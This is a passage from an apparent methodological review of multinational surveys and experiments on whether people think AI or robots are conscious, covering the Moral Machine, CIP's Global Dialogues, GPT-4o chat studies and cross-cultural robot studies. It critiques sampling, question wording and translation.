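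On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the first case, 72% in the second and 51% in the third. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice someone. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between .56 and .67. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who can't easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy.

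The shared order is more convincing than the differences in level, because a national tendency to choose action would raise all three percentages without changing their order. But the samples may make countries look more alike than they are. Among the roughly 20,000 people who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, educated men who enjoy online moral puzzles may differ less from country to country than the general populations do.

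### How researchers use the data now

Awad and colleagues made the individual answers public and allowed others to use them for new questions. Much recent work reuses them without collecting another worldwide sample. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the dilemmas to 52 language models and compared the results with the human AMCEs. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures alignment as the distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones. Both papers compare models with the average visitor to one website in 2016 and 2017.

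*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, is more careful on this point. It instructs the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website, which matches the population the data describe.

National scores are even easier to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores from the project's website as national standards for judging robots. The website rescales each preference so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people, against 0.68 for the United States. Even the lowest national AMCE was about .4, so most Japanese visitors chose the larger group, but someone who didn't know about the rescaling might conclude that they were indifferent to how many people were spared.

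*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reports a study of collective decision-making that treats each of 137 countries as one voter, whatever its population. The study estimates moral preferences from the Moral Machine data. Open data make such studies possible, but later analysis cannot recover the opinions of people who never visited the site.

### What a survey on AI sentience could borrow

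Researchers could use the same design to find out which features make people want to protect a machine. For example, respondents could see two robots in a burning building and choose which one a firefighter should carry out. The software would randomly vary whether each robot cries out when damaged, has a face, speaks, or is expensive to replace. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of crying out would measure how much that feature changes a robot's chance of being chosen. Because price varies independently, this effect could not be due to robots that cry out costing more. Publishing the individual answers would let other researchers try different survey weights.

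They should also let respondents say that it makes no difference which robot the firefighter saves. Someone who thinks robots matter no more than furniture would otherwise have to pick one, and might choose the one with the face. Thousands of such choices could produce a large AMCE even if hardly anyone believed either robot had interests.

Recruiting through a viral website would be a bigger mistake for a survey about AI sentience than it was for the Moral Machine's survey about self-driving cars. The site would probably attract heavy chatbot users, the group most inclined to call ChatGPT conscious in Colombatto and Fleming's survey. Researchers could ask about chatbot use and weight the responses by it, but they would need reliable figures on use in every country. A random sample of a thousand people per country, each answering a dozen dilemmas, would be much smaller than the Moral Machine's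 sample but much easier to interpret.

The choices also would not show what people believe about a machine's inner life. Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to save humans over pets, but this doesn't mean they thought dogs feel nothing. Similarly, a respondent might rescue a crying robot because the sound distresses them, even if they are sure it feels no pain. A picture can show a robot crying but not whether it feels anything, so researchers still have to ask respondents in words whether they believe it does, and those words need translating.

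## Multinational polls on whether AI is conscious

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, reported in *How the World Lives with AI* that "one in three people believe that their AI might be conscious." The figure comes from CIP's Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys covering up to 70 countries. It is a poor estimate of belief in AI consciousness, mainly because it includes people who had only felt that an AI understood their emotions. Other pollsters have much better samples, but they mostly report whether people use AI, like it or worry about it.

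### How Global Dialogues works

Each round surveys about 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, the paid research website that several of the American surveys used. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains that Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. If 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there.

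Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, people from any country in the region can take part until the quota is full. People from the one or two countries where Prolific is best known could therefore fill most of a region's quota.

Software translates CIP's questions into seven languages, and people then adapt the translations. Seven languages can't include the native languages of everyone in 70 countries, so some participants must answer in a second language.

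The sessions also differ from an ordinary poll. Participants write answers to open questions on a platform called Remesh, which translates the answers so that other participants can read and vote on them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes this as deliberation. It is useful for finding statements that many people agree with, but answers may not be independent, because someone who has just read several stories about a caring chatbot may remember a similar moment of their own.

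### "Understood your emotions or seemed conscious"

Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 36.3% of the 1,023 people who answered had experienced a moment when AI seemed "genuinely conscious or understanding". *How the World Lives with AI* gives the same figure for people who had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Both sources paraphrase the question, but Agnew quotes the follow-up, which asked what the AI had said or done that "gave you the impression that it understood your emotions or seemed conscious".

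Survey researchers call a question like this double-barrelled. Someone can say yes because a chatbot gave perceptive advice after a break-up, even if they never considered that the chatbot might be conscious. The table shows two invented populations that would both produce CIP's result.

| What people have felt | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| An AI understood their emotions, but never seemed conscious | 31.3% | 6.3% |
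| An AI seemed conscious, but never understood their emotions | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| **Yes to the joined question** | **36.3%** | **36.3%** |
| **An AI has seemed conscious** | **5.0%** | **30.0%** |

The share of respondents to whom an AI had ever seemed conscious could be anything from 0% to 36.3%. Even the exact share wouldn't measure what people believe. A chatbot can seem conscious for a moment to someone who is sure that it isn't, just as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

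Summaries from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) preserve these distinctions to varying degrees. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that "One in three believe their AI showed consciousness at some point", which omits the emotional half of the question and turns an impression into a belief. *How the World Lives with AI* uses "believe that their AI might be conscious" near the top and, further down, wording that includes both emotion and consciousness. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, a nearly identical summary, uses only the combined wording, so it is the version to quote.

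The joined question also makes countries harder to compare. Suppose 36% say yes in each of two countries. In one, they might mostly be people who use chatbots for comfort, and in the other, people who suspect that the machine has an inner life. Researchers can't check this with statistical tests for measurement invariance, because CIP asked only one question of this kind. Asking two separate questions would fix the problem by filling in every row of the table. CIP invites outsiders to submit questions for future rounds, so a researcher could propose the two questions.

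### What a sample of 1,000 can show

If the 1,023 people were a simple random sample of the world, the margin of error on 36.3% would be about 3 points. The margin for a single country is far larger. Spread evenly over 70 countries, the sample gives about 15 people each, and the usual formula for a 95% margin, at its widest, gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points

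A result of 36% in one of these countries would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 11% to 61%.

Prolific sets its quotas by population, so the real sample isn't spread evenly across countries. A perfectly proportional sample would include about 180 people from India, enough for a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and one person from Portugal.

The 3-point margin for the whole world is also too small. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely each round of Global Dialogues matched the world's population. They divided people into groups by country, gender and age, and calculated:

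index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population)

An index of 0.9 means that 10% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population exactly. The seven rounds scored between 0.33 and 0.36, so roughly two thirds of the sample would have to move. The scores are low partly because there are 2,699 groups, and even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79. The rounds scored much higher on simpler comparisons, averaging 0.83 for continent and 0.99 for gender.

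Weighting can correct for such imbalances, but if a few respondents stand in for millions of people, chance differences among them strongly affect the result. Hadfield and Konya express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

The consciousness question was probably asked in the May or August 2025 round. CIP's post on emotional support draws on those two rounds and an earlier one in March, but the March round had fewer participants than the 1,023 who answered this question. The effective sample sizes for May and August were 233 and 202, which give a margin of error of between 6 and 7 points on the 36.3% figure.

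This estimate may be slightly too pessimistic. Hadfield and Konya's formula counts only respondents who match a group in the population data, and their figures imply that little more than half did. They don't explain why so many failed to match. If the cause was trivial, such as different spellings of country names, the effective sample would be about 400 and the margin of error about 5 points. But the rounds reached very few rural people, and weighting by country and by urban or rural residence leaves an average effective sample of 96, for a margin of about 10 points.

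CIP describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield, who gives a CIP address, and Konya use the more accurate term "purposive sampling", meaning that the organisers choose whom to recruit instead of drawing people at random.

Weighting by age, gender and country also can't correct for how much people use AI, which matters because someone who has never talked to a chatbot has had little chance to feel understood by one. According to CIP, 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month. About a quarter of the world's population is not online, so if that were true worldwide, around nine in ten internet users would have to be using AI this way every month. Much more likely, people who take online surveys for money are unusually heavy users of AI. If so, 36.3% is probably too high for the world, even for the joined question.

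### Arabic-speaking and Southern European respondents

Agnew describes the consciousness question as one of the sharpest cultural divides in the data, with Arabic-speaking regions "categorically rejecting AI consciousness" and Southern European regions open to the possibility. Agnew gives no percentages or sample sizes for either group.

A proportional sample of this size would include about 60 people from the Arab countries and about 20 from Southern Europe. If 12 of the 60 (20%) and 9 of the 20 (45%) said yes, the margin of error on the 25-point difference would be about 24 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from near zero to near 50 points.

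CIP singled out this pair of regions after looking at the results. Hadfield and Konya use a standard division of the world into 22 regions, which gives 231 possible pairs. Some pair will show a dramatic difference by chance, even if people everywhere think the same. CIP would have much better evidence if it had predicted this contrast, or if the contrast appeared again in a second round.

In another Global Dialogues comparison, on AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a proportional sample would include only around ten people from there, and about one of them would have agreed.

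There could still be a real difference between Arabic speakers and Southern Europeans. Agnew suggests that religious or cultural worldviews may influence scepticism. This is plausible because people who believe only God can give a soul have a reason to deny that a machine is conscious. CIP records participants' religion, so researchers could check whether religious participants are more sceptical than non-religious ones in the same region. Differences in chatbot use or translation could also explain the contrast.

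Agnew offers two more pieces of evidence about culture, and neither is convincing. The first is that people who said yes explained their answer with personal experiences, while people who said no tended to give flat rejections. But the question was about whether they had had an experience, so people who said no had none to describe.

The second is a measure of "cultural divergence", which was 0.327 for sceptics and 0.239 for believers. Agnew takes this as a sign that the experience of AI consciousness may be more universal than scepticism about it. But with a yes/no question, the shares answering yes and no must vary by the same amount. If the share saying yes ranges from 20% to 60% across regions, the share saying no ranges from 80% to 40%. Agnew doesn't define the divergence scores, but they must reflect something else, perhaps how the measure treats large and small groups.

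### What people say would convince them

CIP also asked participants how convincing they would find various behaviours as signs of consciousness. Agnew reports the percentages who chose "somewhat" or "very" convincing.

| Behaviour | Convincing |
|---|---|
| Asks spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity | 58.3% |
| Learns and adapts significantly over time | 54.3% |
| Discusses its own goals, motivations or intentions | 49.5% |
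| Makes statements of empathy | 36.5% |

Agnew twice describes learning and adaptation as the highest-scoring behaviour, but gives it 54.3% and spontaneous questions 58.3%. One of the numbers may be a typing error. Swapping two digits in 58.3% gives 53.8%, which would fit Agnew's listing of spontaneous questions second. Either way, the two behaviours score close together, and empathy scores well below both.

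Agnew concludes from these ratings that people judge whether an AI is conscious by how sophisticated its behaviour is, not by what it says about emotions. The ratings support this as a description of what people consider good evidence. They are weaker evidence of what makes an AI seem conscious to people, because participants were judging behaviours from a list.

The pattern is different when people judge real examples of text. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that people saw more consciousness in AI-written responses that expressed emotions or reflected on the AI's own thinking, and less in responses that displayed knowledge. Perhaps people discount emotional statements in the abstract, because they know a company can train a chatbot to produce them, but still respond to them in conversation.

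The open-ended answers in Global Dialogues also include emotional statements. Participants voted on one another's accounts of what had given them the impression of understanding or consciousness. Of the accounts Agnew quotes, the most popular was that the AI slowly began to change its tone (49 people agreed), while 39 agreed with "When he says he understands human feelings". Others were about useful feedback or picking the right tasks, which again shows that many people could say yes to a question combining understanding and consciousness without having consciousness in mind.

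Remesh translates answers automatically, so the "he" in that answer, and the "she" in another that begins "She understood exactly what I meant", may come from the software rather than the respondent. An English speaker who calls a chatbot "she" may be treating it as a person, but "artificial intelligence" is a feminine noun in Spanish, French and Portuguese, and speakers of those languages use feminine pronouns for it just as they do for a table.

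Agnew also points out that leading AI models already do most of the things participants called convincing. If the ratings predicted people's reactions, we might expect a majority to have had the impression that AI was conscious, but only 36.3% said yes, even to an easier question. Some participants may not have seen these behaviours, and many who chose "somewhat convincing" probably meant that the behaviour would be some evidence of consciousness, but not conclusive.

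### Five countries, current and future consciousness

*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a talk abstract, summarises a study with larger national samples. The researchers surveyed 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. If they divided the sample equally, each country had 494 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, before allowing for any recruitment bias.

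The researchers measured perceived agency and perceived experience, and asked about consciousness in AI now and in the future. Perceived agency and perceived experience both predicted whether people attributed consciousness to AI, but experience was the stronger predictor for current AI and agency for future AI.

People may use different standards for the two questions. They may judge whether today's AI is conscious by whether it feels anything, but expect that a machine that already plans and acts well will eventually become conscious too. The word "conscious", which Gray and colleagues' respondents linked to both feeling and agency, could also change meaning between the questions. Some respondents may take "conscious AI" in the future to mean little more than very capable AI.

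The five countries also differed less in their expectations for the future than in their views of current AI. This is some evidence against the idea that people in certain countries just agree more with every statement, since that habit would normally raise both sets of answers. But the scale's upper limit could still make the gap in expectations look smaller than it is. Suppose that on a five-point scale, the average for current AI is 2.0 in one country and 3.5 in another, and people in both expect a large increase. The first average can rise by 3 points, but the second by only 1.5. If both end up near 4.5, the gap disappears partly because the scale limited the second country's increase.

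The abstract contains no averages or correlations, so readers can't tell from it how large any of these differences are. It also doesn't name the survey languages. Recruiting only English speakers in all five countries would avoid translation but create a sampling problem. Only about one in ten Indians speaks English, and those who do are more educated and better off than average. Such a survey might therefore understate or overstate the difference between the Indian and British populations.

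The researchers also found that people who attributed more of a mind to AI described it in more emotional terms. Unrepresentative samples distort this kind of association less than they distort a ranking of countries, but the association can't show whether attributing a mind to AI causes the emotion or the reverse.

### What the largest polls ask

Some surveys are large enough to compare countries properly. The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), covered more than 21,000 people in 21 countries and 36 languages. Interviewers mostly reached people by dialling random phone numbers. They interviewed 1,026 people in Tunisia alone, three more than answered the Global Dialogues question about consciousness worldwide. But UNDP designed the survey to study how people see AI's effects on their lives and on development.

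Two commercial polls from 2026 have a similar focus, and neither features consciousness among its main results. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries, and its main findings concern excitement, nervousness, and the effects of AI on daily life and work. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more positive than people in Europe and North America. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents Gallup's results from 37 countries, where optimism outweighed concern overall but people in Western countries were especially worried.

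The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, covers several populations that surveys about AI minds have mostly missed, including people in Japan, Taiwan, Egypt and Morocco. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses its data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Interviewers asked them whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of the 33,803 who chose good or bad chose good (unweighted). Interviewers separately recorded when someone had never heard of AI. A worldwide poll on AI consciousness would need to do the same to avoid counting people who don't know what AI is as sceptics or as undecided.

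YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong about romance and sex with machines. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* reports that the pollsters found "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets", with Asian respondents more accepting.

These results don't support the claim that Asians are more willing than Westerners to see a mind in a machine. People can be optimistic about AI because it saves them time, and someone might accept an artificial partner because it has no feelings to hurt. To find out whether people in Japan or Indonesia are more likely to think that AI is conscious, pollsters have to ask them directly.

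Pollsters could develop a question about AI consciousness the way Gallup developed its questions about AI. Before adding AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, Gallup held 48 cognitive interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that most interviewees took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. Most respondents would therefore probably take a question about whether "AI" is conscious to be about chatbots, even if the researchers also have robots in mind.

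Gallup tested an abstract definition of AI as technology that lets computers do things that "usually require human thinking". Participants found it confusing, and Gallup replaced it with examples of what AI does and the names of tools that people in each country know. The abstract definition would have been a worse problem in a survey about consciousness, because it would have suggested to respondents that AI does something like thinking, just before they judged whether it has a mind.

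The interviewers also asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. Many felt both, so Gallup split the question into separate yes/no questions about different emotions. Similar interviews would probably have revealed the problem with CIP's double-barreled question, since interviewers could have asked people who said yes whether they meant that the AI understood them or that it seemed conscious.

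## Multinational experiments with chatbots and robots

People who answer a poll about AI may have very different machines in mind, such as a chatbot that helped with a tax form or a robot in a film. This problem also affects Global Dialogues. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same machine to judge. In the largest experiments of this kind, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then rated it. Countries differed most clearly in how humanlike people found it, which is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

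### Four minutes with GPT-4o

A team that included several Google employees ran two experiments and reported them in December 2025. For the first, they recruited 1,100 people from an online panel: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, South Korea, Japan, India, Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They had also planned a Chinese sample but could not run the model in China.

Participants chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The chatbot used each country's survey language, which was Hindi in India and English in Nigeria. Its instructions stopped it from claiming to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, participants rated it on ten five-point scales, including how humanlike, intelligent and conscious it was. They also described in their own words anything specific that had made them feel they were or were not talking to a human.

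On the rating scale, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. In the open answers, fewer than 0.5% (at most five people out of 1,100) mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Participants wrote instead about how the conversation flowed, how fast the chatbot replied and whether it seemed to take their perspective.

The gap suggests that many of the 75% had no settled opinion before they saw the question. A closed question introduces the idea of consciousness and has people choose a point on a scale. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat about noodles may choose a high number because the chatbot was attentive, and never think about the matter again. The 75% figure also depends on which points of the scale count as "conscious", as did the 67% in the American survey who would not rule consciousness out.

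But the 0.5% is not an estimate of belief either. The open questions asked what had made the chatbot seem human, and people naturally answer with things they can observe. If asked how they knew that a caller was a real person, most people would mention the voice or a joke, not the caller's consciousness, even though they don't doubt that the caller is conscious. The open answers show what people notice and the ratings show what they will agree to when asked, but neither shows how many people came away believing that GPT-4o had an inner life. A follow-up question to those who gave high ratings ("What did you mean by conscious?") would have come closer to measuring that belief.

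The researchers also used an AI model to sort the open answers into 38 labels, and checked its work against two human coders on 100 participants. The coders agreed only modestly with each other, with an average kappa of .28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's average F1 score, which combines how many of the right labels it found with how many of its labels were right, was .53 out of 1. A label that applies to fewer than one person in 200 would hardly appear in a check of 100 people, so the model's accuracy on it is unknown. Still, if the model missed half of the mentions, the true figure would be only about 1%.

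### Two groups of countries

The countries fell into two groups by average rating for "humanlike". The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

A gap of 0.69 points means little without knowing how much individuals differ. The second experiment used the same item, and its published results imply a standard deviation of about 1.2. (The main effect there was 0.386 with a *t* value of 5.59, so its standard error was 0.069. With about 600 people in each group, the standard deviation is 0.069 × √(600 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.2.) The standardised difference is then:

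0.69 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.58

This is a medium-sized difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the second about two times in three.

The researchers identified the groups after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap between them. If all ten countries had the same true average, sorting the sample averages and splitting them into a top six and a bottom four would still produce a gap of about 0.18 points by chance. The observed gap is nearly four times as large, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. The boundary between the groups is less certain, because the average for a country with 100 participants has a margin of error of about 0.24 points, and a new sample could move a country near the boundary into the other group.

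Japan and South Korea fall in the same group as Germany and the United States, so the grouping does not fit a contrast between East and West. Distance from American culture does not clearly account for it either. The researchers measured this distance by how differently people in two countries answer questions about values. Its correlation with the ratings was .52 (*p* = .127), but with only ten countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.16 to .87. The four countries in the lower group are also the four richest, so any of the many things associated with national income could be involved.

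### Language, answering habits and panels

Translation is the most obvious possible explanation. The chatbot researchers took their items from earlier questionnaires, including Godspeed. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), the questionnaire includes the pairs "machinelike/humanlike" and "unconscious/conscious", and its developers reported no test of validity. Bartneck's *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (2023) reports translations into 19 languages, contributed by other researchers. The table shows how some of the versions on Bartneck's website translate the two key words. The chatbot researchers may have used other wordings, but their translators faced the same choices.

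| Language | "Humanlike" | "Conscious" |
|---|---|---|
| German | *wie ein Mensch* (like a person) | *hat ein Bewusstsein* (has a consciousness) |
| Spanish | *con aspecto humano* (with a human appearance) | *consciente* |
| Japanese | *ningenteki* (human, also humane) | *ishiki o motte iru* (has *ishiki*) |
| Korean | *ingan gateun* (like a human) | *uisik-i inneun* (has *uisik*) |
| Arabic | *shabīh bil-insān* (resembling a human) | *mudrik* (aware, perceptive) |

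The Arabic *mudrik* is a weaker term than the German *hat ein Bewusstsein*. A chatbot that follows a conversation could reasonably count as *mudrik*, while the German phrase sounds like a claim about what the machine has inside it. The Spanish translation of "humanlike" refers to appearance, which makes little sense for a text-only chatbot.

The same collection contains two mistranslations of "sensible" in the pair "foolish/sensible". The Dutch version has *gevoelig* and the Chinese version has *mǐngǎn de*, which both mean "sensitive". Dutch and Chinese respondents have therefore been rating how sensitive a robot is on a scale meant to measure its intelligence.

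Translation can't explain all the differences, though, because Nigerians and Americans both answered in English and ended up in different groups. Most Nigerians speak another language at home and may use the English words a little differently, but they read the questionnaire without translation.

Response styles could also raise the ratings in one group of countries. To create the whole gap, about seven in ten people in the first group would have to choose one point higher than people with the same opinion in the second. That seems a large effect for response styles alone, though they could easily explain part of the gap. The researchers published their data, so someone could compare the other nine items. If the first group also rated the chatbot 0.69 points higher for "competent", "warm" and all the others, we could learn little from the gap about human-likeness in particular.

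An invariance test is not much use here. The researchers chose the ten items to cover different qualities and did not mean to add them into one score. Only three of them ("conscious", "moral" and "soul") were meant to relate to sentience, and the first step of the test can hardly fail with three items.

The makeup of the samples may matter more. As in other online surveys, the panels in Nigeria and India probably reached a narrower, more educated public than the one in Germany. The Nigerian sample also excludes anyone who can't comfortably chat in English. The researchers discarded responses from 481 people, about 30% of participants, for inattention or poor-quality answers. That was probably necessary, but it makes the remaining 100 people per country even less representative of the public.

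Finally, the chatbot's fluency may have varied by language, since GPT-4o had probably learned from far more English than Hindi or Indonesian. Clumsier replies should make a chatbot seem less human, but the Indian and Indonesian ratings show the opposite. However, some participants named typing errors as a sign of humanity, so clumsier replies could also have raised those ratings.

### Making the chatbot more humanlike

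The second experiment is stronger because the researchers changed the chatbot instead of only comparing countries. They recruited 400 people each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil and randomly assigned them to one of four versions of GPT-4o, which had a humanlike design, added sociability, both or neither. The humanlike design included a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal language and replies that varied in speed and length. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

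Neither wording nor answering habits can explain a difference between versions within a country. Compared with the plainest version, the design change raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.20 points, sociability raised it by 0.18, and both together raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect is about a third of a standard deviation and a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries.

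Ratings of consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations in the whole sample, so any effect on ratings of consciousness was probably small. People apparently treat "acts like a person" and "is conscious" as different questions, at least after a short chat about food. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people see more consciousness in AI-written text that expresses emotion. One possible reason is that the researchers did not let the chatbot claim any feelings of its own. A claim such as "I was lonely before you wrote" gives people different evidence to judge than a warm remark such as "I'm sorry to hear that."

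When the researchers looked at each country separately, the combined version raised the "humanlike" rating significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This pattern could arise without any cultural difference. With about 100 people per version in each country, an effect of this size would reach significance only about 60% of the time, so even if the effect were identical in all six countries, we should expect a significant result in three or four of them.

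The trust results are even more fragile. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions. They had also read that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to be careful with even a friendly partner.

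The results varied by country. Brazilians who talked with more humanlike versions reported trusting the AI more and being more willing to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less of both when they talked with the version that had a humanlike design but no added warmth. The researchers suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines may find such touches inauthentic. That could be right, but the analysis produced 108 estimates, covering six countries, six outcomes and three altered versions, and about five would be significant by chance if nothing had any effect. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about single countries. Because of an upload problem, they also never formally registered their analysis plan in advance. I would want to see the contrast between Brazil and Japan replicated in a new sample before relying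 on it.

### East Asian and North American attitudes to social chatbots

A team in Canada avoided live conversations, partly because a chatbot might speak worse Japanese than English. Their first study compared 419 students of East Asian heritage with 256 of European heritage, all at one Canadian university. The students said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

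| Expected to enjoy more | East Asian heritage | European heritage |
|---|---|---|
| A friend than a chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| A stranger than a chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Both groups rated the chatbot lowest, but the students of East Asian heritage rated it almost as high as a stranger. Those born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly more than those born there, which fits a cultural explanation.

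The researchers then tested whether beliefs about machine minds could explain the difference. A full questionnaire on seeing human qualities in things did not significantly explain it. One item from the questionnaire, "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness", which AIMS also uses, did so significantly, but it accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.55-point difference. The researchers selected this item after the full questionnaire had failed to explain the difference.

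The second study was preregistered and had 984 participants: 360 Americans recruited through Prolific, and 310 people in Japan and 314 in China recruited through another company's panels. Everyone answered in their own language. Americans again expected to enjoy a stranger's company more than a chatbot's, but Chinese participants expected the opposite. A habit of choosing high or extreme numbers can't change which of the two someone rates higher, so this result is some of the best evidence in this area for a real difference between countries. However, it concerns what people expect to enjoy, not whether they think the chatbot has a mind.

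Participants also read a conversation and learned that one speaker had felt a close emotional connection to the other, who was described as a chatbot to half of them and as a human to the rest. Americans approved of the bond with a chatbot less than the bond with a human, by 0.60 standard deviations. Among Chinese participants, the difference was 0.18 and not significant. The team had predicted a similar contrast for Japan, and had expected the chatbot to unnerve Americans more than Chinese or Japanese participants, but the results supported none of these three predictions.

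Chinese and Japanese participants both scored higher than Americans on a new questionnaire about seeing human qualities in technology, and these scores statistically accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment. The team validated the questionnaire with the American sample, but the article does not mention a test of whether it works the same way in Chinese and Japanese. Japanese participants also reported both more approval and more unease than Americans, whether the conversation was with a human or a chatbot. People can feel both, but a general tendency to agree would produce the same result and could also raise scores on the questionnaire.

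The team also excluded far more people in Asia. About 34% of Chinese and 29% of Japanese participants misremembered who the conversation partner was, compared with 10% of Americans. The significant differences between countries remained when the team included everyone, so the exclusions probably did not cause them.

The Japanese results are hard to reconcile with the ten-country experiment, where Japan was in the group that found GPT-4o less humanlike. Perhaps Japanese people are more open to the general idea of a humanlike machine but more critical of a particular one. Or the results may differ because the studies used different panels and questions. Chinese and Japanese participants answered differently even within the Canadian team's study, so the claim that East Asians see more humanity in machines is too simple.

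### Reaction times and a ball game

Self-reports also depend on how people want to appear. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, gave Dutch and Japanese participants a questionnaire and the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time task in which people sort pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, robots share a key with bad words and humans share the other with good words. In another, the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster in the first round is taken to have a more favourable association with humans. Scores run from −2 to 2. A score above 0.15 counts as at least a slight preference for humans, and one above 0.35 as a moderate preference.

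The questionnaire results suggested that Japanese participants were more positive about robots, but the difference was not consistent across the two experiments. In the first, it was mainly in feelings about robots with emotions. In the second, which had older participants, it was in attitudes to interacting with robots. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the countries in either experiment.

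| Preference for humans over ... | Dutch, first | Japanese, first | Dutch, second | Japanese, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| on-screen avatars | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Diana and colleagues suggest that people in a country known for liking robots may describe themselves as friendlier to robots than they are. Consistent with this, Japanese participants' questionnaire answers were unrelated to their reaction times, while the two were weakly correlated among Dutch participants (.23 to .31). But the reaction-time test treats humans and robots as opposites, and people may have pictured quite different robots when they filled in the questionnaire. More than half of the 669 people recruited did not complete the study, often for technical reasons. Neither the questionnaire nor the reaction-time test measures beliefs about robot consciousness.

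Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, analysed the behaviour of 57 British and 58 Chinese participants in an online ball-tossing game with a human player and the robot iCub. Each time participants received the ball, they had half a second to choose whom to throw it to. Those with more collectivist values, such as loyalty to their group, threw to the robot more often, whichever country they came from. The effect was small. If someone threw to the robot half the time, a person one point higher on the collectivism scale would do so about 54% of the time.

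All the participants used Prolific and spoke fluent English, so the Chinese sample may not resemble most people in China. The researchers also discarded 43% of the throws because people had pressed a key too quickly to be reacting. They seem to have analysed the throws as if each came from a different person, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

With those reservations, one result suggests that people's behaviour towards a robot can be a poor guide to their beliefs about its mind. Marchesi and colleagues expected people who attributed more intentions and free will to robots to throw to iCub more often. They found no relationship among the British participants, and Chinese participants who attributed more of a mind to robots threw to iCub slightly less often. The researchers speculate that in a collectivist culture, a robot with "a mind of its own" may seem less like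 a member of the group. If they are right, someone who took friendly treatment of a robot as a sign of belief in its mind would have misjudged the Chinese participants in particular.

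## From beliefs about minds to claims about moral status

Even if pollsters knew exactly how many people think AI is conscious, they wouldn't know whether those people care more about AI as a result, or whether they ought to. Researchers and journalists make worldwide claims about all three, and each claim needs different support.

| What the claim is about | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
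| How common a belief is | "A third of people think AI is conscious" | representative samples, and a question that means the same in every language |
| How one belief affects another | "People care about whatever they think can feel" | comparable associations within each country, and experiments to show cause |
| What humans owe AI | "AI deserves moral consideration" | an argument with at least one moral premise |

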